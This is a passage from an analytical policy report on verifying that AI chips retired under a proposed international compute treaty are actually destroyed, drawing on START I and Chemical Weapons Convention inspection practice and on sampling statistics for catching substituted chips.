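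How dangerous scattered chips are depends on how well AI developers can train one model across many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine splitting a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centers with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30 percent more than using a single site, they argue, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, pessimistically assume that training across distant sites will lose little efficiency, and conclude that rules must cover small data centers as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues limit their own scheme to uses of thousands of chips over several months, to avoid intruding on smaller work.

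A state could also introduce the rules in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents might have to declare within the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30, with smaller sites following later. This would give inspectors time to build capacity. They warn that it would also give states more opportunities to hide chips, and a false retirement recorded before a site's deadline would be especially hard to check.

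The case for exempting chips by age is simpler. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make the old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. Baker suggests that chips held in compulsory storage before destruction could be unusable or obsolete by the time they were shredded. An operator that retired 8,000 chips a year and had to store each for six years would eventually have 48,000 in storage, which would need space and guards but no power.

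The case against an age exemption is that training methods improve while the chips sit in storage, so the same chips could later train models that were once far beyond them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a given level of AI performance takes about a third as much computing each year as it did the year before. On that estimate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. If the trend continued for six years, the same result would take less than a seven-hundredth of the original computing.

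Whether age makes a chip harmless therefore depends on what the agreement is for. Old chips matter less each year to a balance between rivals, but they may matter more if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability. Scher and colleagues want to prevent such a model, but their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. If those restrictions work, they should slow the rise in old chips' importance.

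Requiring less detail for old chips would probably be safer than dropping them from the records. Owners could report A100s in batches, with one certificate per batch, while newer chips would still need individual entries. This would reduce paperwork but keep a working cluster of 9,600 chips in the records after it turned six years old.

### The burden on small owners

A university laboratory with three H100 servers would have 24 chips, well over the threshold. It might have to move them into a larger data center, and each time a chip failed, it would have to wait two weeks before sending it for repair. Large operators can spread this burden over many chips. A company that retires 8,000 chips a year could send one notice every two weeks covering about 300, whereas the laboratory may have only one broken chip to report and no staff who handle declarations.

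Scher and colleagues reply that the laboratory could still own its chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and Thiergart suggest offering tax incentives or help with infrastructure to universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centers, or providing cheap shared computing so they don't need their own chips. These measures would answer most of the objection for people who only run software, but would not help researchers who study the hardware and need to handle it.

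Consolidating chips also reduces the number of sites to inspect. Baker found estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers worldwide, not all of which have advanced AI chips, while the IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year. A threshold of 16 chips could add many small sites. Under Article V, the technical body could demand further consolidation if there were too many sites to monitor.

### Commercial secrecy

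Disposal entries could reveal sensitive commercial and military information. A competitor could use them to work out how many chips a company has, how often they fail, when it is replacing them and who buys the old ones. A foreign intelligence service might learn which suppliers serve a military data center. Harack and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, because states believe that the openness needed to show compliance makes them less secure. Such worries can defeat an agreement. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

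Supporters of a register can reply that the entries contain no models, training data or software, which are what AI companies most need to protect. The technical body could keep individual entries confidential and publish only national totals.

Cryptography might reduce the exposure further. Shavit proposes that companies publish hashes of their training records. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file is altered but doesn't reveal its contents. A company could publish a hash of each disposal entry and later reveal only the entries that inspectors selected. It would need to mix random data into each hash, because serial numbers are easy to guess. But inspectors could not match every seller's report with the buyer's without seeing both.

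### Sales to countries outside the agreement

Under the draft treaty, sales of AI chips, new or used, would normally be approved only between member states. The register would not cover a chip that reached a country outside the agreement, and no one there would have to report its repair, resale or destruction.

One objection is that poorer countries outside the agreement would lose access to cheap secondhand chips. Belfield proposes similar limits on the newest chips and accepts that critics may see them as creating an unfair divide, like the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Scher and colleagues reply that a country could get chips by joining. Until it did, its companies could rent computing in member states, where inspectors would monitor the chips, although the coalition could restrict renting too.

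Smuggling is a harder objection to answer. Belfield acknowledges that export limits encourage it but considers the amount so far relatively small. That is difficult to accept if Epoch AI is right that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing. If a treaty banned sales to outsiders, they would probably offer more for used chips, which would make it more profitable to sell a chip that the register lists as shredded.

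## Checking that retired chips have been destroyed

Witnesses at a shredder can confirm that something went into it, but they can't tell what it was from the fragments, because a $31,000 processor and a worthless copy leave much the same heap of silicon, copper and plastic. Inspectors therefore have to identify each object before it goes into the shredder, just as nuclear inspectors have to check plutonium before a plant seals it in glass.

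Suppose Larkhill Cloud, the imaginary operator from the earlier example, presents 8,000 H100s for destruction but secretly wants to keep 800. The check has five steps, and each blocks a different trick.

| Step | What inspectors do | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the register | Scan every label and compare it with Larkhill's list and the register | Absent chips, and serial numbers used twice |
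| Confirm the processor | Test a random sample | Dummies or cheaper chips under copied labels |
| Keep custody | Seal the crates and watch them until destruction | Swaps between the test and the shredder |
| Destroy | Watch the chips go in and examine what comes out | Chips diverted inside the plant, and usable pieces |
| Certify | Sign a list of the destroyed chips jointly with Larkhill | Later changes to the list |

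If inspectors find only 7,988 of the 8,000 labels, the certificate covers 7,988 chips at most. The other 12 stay on the register as missing. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a retired chip counts as working until this last step is complete.

### How missile and chemical weapons inspectors did it

Arms control treaties already follow this order. The US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) contains detailed rules for destroying mobile missiles under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear weapons.

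The owner brought each missile to a designated site. Before the inspection, the owner had to remove the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads. It could also remove the guidance electronics and separate the missile into stages. Inspectors then confirmed the type and number of missiles by looking and measuring, and read each missile's unique identifier. If they could not tell which type was inside a launch canister, the owner had to resolve the doubt, by taking the missile out if necessary.

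Inspectors then watched the destruction. Workers burned or blew up any stage that still contained solid fuel. They cut the motor cases and nozzles in half, crushed them, flattened them or blew them up. If they cut up a canister built in segments, they had to cut each segment at a point away from its assembly joints, which made the canister harder to put back together. The leader of the inspection team and an escort from the host country then signed a factual report of what the team had observed.

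The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles used the same sequence. Its elimination protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required an inspector to confirm and record the type and number of items immediately before elimination started.

START I also covered weapons that broke or disappeared. If an owner judged a missile to be damaged beyond repair, it still had to destroy the missile under the normal procedures, including inspection. If a missile was lost in an accident, the owner only had to give notice, and the missile stopped counting from the date the owner gave. That exception was tolerable for missiles because each side had a limited number and a run of accidents would have attracted attention. A chip agreement should not copy this exception, because an operator with 100,000 chips could lose a few hundred without anyone finding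 it strange.

Parties can disagree about what must be destroyed even when the procedure is detailed. Baker records that in 2001 Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile, and lists this among Russia's relatively minor or tenuous complaints. A similar dispute could arise over chips if an agreement did not specify whether an owner must destroy the memory and the circuit board along with the processor.

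The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter about custody. The OPCW, which implements the convention, sets out the verification rules in *A. Declarations*. They require at least four hours' written notice before each shipment leaves a store for a destruction plant. Inspectors verify the shipment's arrival and contents, and may then follow the weapons through the holding area and the destruction process to the end product, including the "mutilation of metal parts". They also get access to the plant at least 60 days before destruction starts, to test their instruments and review the engineering. In an equivalent review of a chip shredder, inspectors would look for a second outlet or a hidden bin.

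States have accepted such checks on a large scale. According to Scher and colleagues, START I involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 declared chemical weapons production facilities. However, missiles are easier to recognise than processors. They are also harder to fake, because a government that wanted to substitute 800 fake missiles would have had to build them.

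### Telling a real processor from a copy

A label is easy to copy, as the alleged dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest. A stronger test would use an identifier and a secret key that the maker has built into the processor. Inspectors would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and inspectors would check the signature against the maker's records. A short computing task would then show whether the chip is as fast as an H100.

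Inspectors would have to run this test on their own equipment, without any outside connection. Otherwise, a dummy could pass the random number to the real chip in another building and relay the answer. The key also has to remain secret, because someone who extracted it could make another device answer as if it were the chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* makes a permanent built-in identifier a priority for chip designers, along with protection against attacks that extract a chip's keys.

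A larger problem is that many retired chips no longer work and can't respond. Inspectors could open a sample of these and use a microscope to compare the processor's layout with that of a genuine one. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar check for new chips, in which inspectors confirm that a few randomly selected ones match the approved design. Opening a chip can ruin it, but this hardly matters if the owner is about to shred it.

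The microscope would reveal an empty package or a cheaper processor, but it might not reveal that a failed H100 had been substituted for a working one. Larkhill could buy 800 failed H100s from a repair shop, give them the serial numbers of 800 working chips and present them for destruction in place of the working ones. To prevent this, the maker would need to put a mark on the processor itself that can still be read after the chip fails electrically, and the register would need to include that mark. The draft treaty's limits on salvage would also help, because they would make failed chips harder to buy.

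### How many chips to test

Scanning 8,000 labels at ten seconds each takes about 22 hours, so inspectors can check every label. Signature tests and microscope work take longer, but a random sample is usually enough for these.

If a fraction *f* of the items is false, a single random check misses the false items with probability 1 − *f*. All of *n* independent checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

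*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

| Share of items that are false | False chips in a lot of 8,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 29 |
| 5% | 400 | 59 |
| 1% | 80 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,995 |

The formula allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. If they never repeat a chip, they need slightly fewer checks, and in the last row the number falls to about 2,500.

Inspectors would probably find at least one of Larkhill's 800 false chips in 29 checks. If Larkhill kept only 80 chips, inspectors would need ten times as many checks to have the same chance of catching it. Smaller thefts are harder to find, but they also supply less computing, so the parties to an agreement could choose the sample size based on how many missing chips they can tolerate.

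The number of checks needed depends on the share of false items rather than the size of the lot, which is a good reason to test chips as they leave the register. If an operator holds 100,000 H100s, 800 dummies are 0.8 percent of the total, and finding one would take about 373 checks. The same dummies are 10 percent of the destruction lot, so finding one there would take fewer checks. For a worldwide system, Baker estimates that inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation involving 10,000 to 100,000 of 2.5 billion chips.

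These figures apply only if inspectors choose at random. If Larkhill chose which crates to open, it could put the dummies in the others. In a method that Baker takes from Shavit, inspectors name a random set of identifiers and the operator has to produce those chips. Larkhill should also have to hand over its complete list before it learns which identifiers the inspectors have drawn.

These figures also hold only if the test recognises every false item. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks becomes 1 − (1 − *f*/2)ⁿ, where *f* is the fraction of the lot that is false. A lot with 10 percent false items then needs 59 checks instead of 29 for a 95 percent chance. If the test only reads labels and the labels are good copies, no number of checks will help. More checks also won't expose dead H100s presented under other chips' serial numbers, unless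 inspectors can read a mark that the owner can't transfer.

A small number of checks per lot can catch an operator that cheats repeatedly. Suppose Larkhill retires its chips in 12 monthly lots and falsifies 1 percent of each. Twenty-nine checks per lot have a 25 percent chance of detecting the cheating in any one lot, but a 97 percent chance of detecting it at least once over the year. By then, some of the falsely declared chips may have been running elsewhere for months.

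### Inspectors and cameras at the shredder

Baker's system of chip accounts has two measures for the sites that destroy chips. In an "elimination inspection", an inspector is present while staff carry out specified procedures. Unattended surveillance equipment also records what happens at these sites.

For a large operator, an inspector's travel would cost more than their time at the shredder, because a monthly lot of about 670 chips would take under two hours to shred at one chip every ten seconds. Travel would cost even more if many small firms each had a few chips to destroy. Those firms could send their chips to a shared facility, although a longer journey gives more chances to swap the contents of a crate. Inspectors could counter this by testing a second random sample at the shredder.

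Cameras are cheaper than witnesses but easier to fool, and Avellar warns that someone could use AI to create a synthetic feed. Footage from a camera that inspectors installed and sealed, and that signs its own recordings, would be harder to fake than a video call in which the owner holds the phone. Even that footage wouldn't show what was under the lids of 8,000 modules falling into a shredder, so cameras can replace some of the witnesses but not the identity test.

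Independent auditors could do some of this work if governments had too few inspectors. Avellar notes that in July 2026 the US agency in charge of export controls had no system for accrediting such auditors. Baker would also let inspectors interview people and collect tips. Staff at a disposal firm may be the most likely to notice that crates are being smuggled out.

### What shredding, melting and disabling leave behind

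Scher and colleagues' draft would allow owners either to destroy a chip or to make it permanently inoperable, using methods approved by the treaty's technical body. It names no preferred method. The comparison below is based on how the chips are built, since the methods have not yet been tested under a treaty.

| Method | What could remain usable | What an inspector can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Shredding | Little, if the pieces are small enough | That the chips went in, and the size of the pieces |
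| Melting | Metals | That the material went in, and the weight and composition of what came out |
| Cutting or drilling through the processor | Memory, power circuits and the board | The damage to each chip, even months later |
| Electronic disabling | All the other parts, and the processor if someone can reverse it | That the chip does not respond |

A shredder that lets 40 mm pieces through could in principle pass an H100's processor whole. The processor has an area of about 814 square millimetres, roughly a square with 29 mm sides, and the memory stacks are about a centimetre across. Workers could also remove valuable parts before a module reached the shredder, so inspectors would have to check that each module arrived complete.

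Melting destroys the parts most thoroughly and leaves the least evidence. It also usually means sending the material to a smelter, which adds another journey that someone has to guard.

Electronic disabling is the least convincing proof of destruction. An owner might send a command that erases the chip's keys or burns out internal connections so that it no longer starts. But inspectors would struggle to tell a permanently disabled chip from one that would restart on a secret command, particularly if they didn't trust the company or country that designed it.

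Inspectors can still recognise a processor after it has been cut through. Under START I, workers destroyed bombers in a similar way. They cut off the tail and wings, severed the fuselage, and left the remains in view of satellites for 90 days unless inspectors came to confirm the destruction sooner. For chips, the best procedure may be to combine cutting with shredding. Workers would cut each processor in half in front of an inspector, photograph the halves beside the serial number, and shred everything afterwards. If a doubt arose before the shredding, inspectors could re-examine the halves.

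### Storage until the chips are obsolete

Baker suggests compulsory storage as a possible alternative to elimination inspections, because diverting chips that were already obsolete would matter much less.

Storing retired chips lets inspectors correct their mistakes. If they doubt an entry, they can return and ask to see the chip, as they can with retained nuclear waste. Baker seems to have more confidence in storage than in elimination inspections, where inspectors watch chips being shredded. Baker thinks that the waiting period, production monitoring and random inspections of stored chips could together detect at least 90 percent of attempts to get chips to undeclared locations. That combination does not include elimination inspections.

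The disadvantage of storage is that the chips still exist. If a government seized the 48,000 stored H100s in the earlier example and ran them all at 40 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under 15 hours. Installing them would take far longer, because the government would need servers, a network and about 34 megawatts for the chips alone. But it would not have to buy or smuggle any chips. Storage therefore works well if the parties to an agreement mainly fear secret diversion, but poorly if they fear an open breach.

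Storage sites could keep the chips apart from their servers and network equipment to slow such a breach. Inspectors would also have to keep checking the stock. If 800 of the 48,000 chips were dummies, inspectors who checked 179 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

### What a recycler's paperwork is worth

Companies already receive certificates from the firms that dispose of their electronics. No one knows how often those certificates are false, and the best recent evidence is about where the equipment goes.

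In October 2025 the Basel Action Network (BAN), a US group that campaigns against exports of toxic waste, published *Following the Smoke*, an investigation of ten American companies. BAN combined trade data, field observations and GPS trackers, and concluded that large brokers appeared to be helping to export electronic waste to developing countries. BAN's director, Jim Puckett, told the trade publication Resource Recycling that the firms "advertise themselves as recyclers" but were "basically packing and shipping". He added that clients often did not realise how far their material travelled.

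BAN estimates that the United States exports more than 1,900 containers, or about 33,000 tonnes, of electronic waste a month. Malaysia was the main destination, and BAN estimates that these shipments may have made up about 6 percent of all US exports to the country from 2023 to 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Malaysian authorities began seizing containers in May 2024 after receiving alerts, which gives some support to this account beyond BAN's own work.

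These findings come from a campaign group, BAN, and concern ordinary electronics. They don't establish that any firm certified the destruction of AI chips it had actually sold, since a company can export old equipment without having promised to shred it. But they do undermine the assumption that clients know what happens to their equipment after a recycler collects it. If BAN is right, a register that accepted recyclers' certificates without a witness to the destruction would depend on an industry in which some large firms mainly pass equipment on to others.

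Chip inspectors could also hide GPS trackers in loads of retired chips. If a disposal firm diverted 10 percent of its loads, tracking 29 randomly chosen loads would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of catching at least one diversion. This works only if the trackers keep transmitting and the firm doesn't find them.

### The cost of destroying chips that still work

Under a certified destruction requirement, owners could still sell working chips they no longer want to other registered holders. They would lose the resale value if they couldn't find an approved buyer, or if the paperwork made a sale more trouble than it was worth. If a quarter of Larkhill's 8,000 retired H100s still worked and it shredded them all, it would give up $30 million to $40 million at HOBI's resale prices.

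The added waste would be small compared with the whole electronics trade. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so 8,000 chips in complete servers come to 130 tonnes. That is 0.4 percent of what BAN estimates the United States exports in a month. Shredding only the chip modules and reusing the power supplies, ordinary processors and racks would reduce the waste further. Tonnage understates the environmental impact, though, because making a replacement chip takes energy, water and chemicals.

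Reuse also has an environmental downside. Over a year at full power, the 9,600 A100s from the eBay listing would use about 18 gigawatt-hours more electricity than enough new B300s to match their total peak speed. Keeping their 1,200 servers in use would avoid a one-time total of roughly 156 tonnes of waste. Scrapping the old chips could be better or worse for the environment, depending on how the electricity is generated and how much energy it took to make the new ones.

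### Agreed destruction between rivals

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a deal in which the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of the chips they would otherwise keep using, once AI reached an agreed level of capability. Greenblatt argues that this is easier to verify than a rule about how chips may be used. Inspectors need to watch a chip being shredded only once, but they have to keep checking what a working chip computes to confirm that it isn't helping to develop more capable AI.

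He accepts that a well-run agreement on how chips are used would probably be better than destroying them, since it would leave them available for safety research and ordinary business. If a country with a million H100s destroyed half of them, it would scrap hardware worth $7.5 billion to $10 billion at HOBI's prices and create about 8,000 tonnes of waste. One objection to comparing this with nuclear disarmament is that even old chips can do useful civilian work, while surplus warheads do nothing for the economy.

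The deal also depends on each side knowing roughly how many chips the other has. Supporters think intelligence agencies could probably estimate the total to within 5 percent. That may be optimistic, given that estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production by SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50 percent.

A 5 percent undercount matters more as the cuts get deeper. Suppose a country has a million chips but its rival knows of only 950,000. If both agree to destroy half, the country destroys 475,000 and keeps 525,000, which is 5 percent more than the 500,000 it should have. If they agree to destroy 90 percent, it destroys 855,000 and keeps 145,000, which is 45 percent more than the 100,000 it should have. Even perfect monitoring of the shredding would not reduce this excess, because the hidden 50,000 chips would never be sent to the shredder.

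The two governments could destroy their chips in stages, as the Chemical Weapons Convention required for the most dangerous weapons. Each state had to destroy at least 1 percent of those weapons within three years of the convention's entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. The small first stage gave inspectors and owners experience before most of the weapons had to be destroyed. Chips lose their value too quickly for a ten-year schedule, but stages a few months apart would give each side time to improve its estimate of the other's total before the largest reductions.
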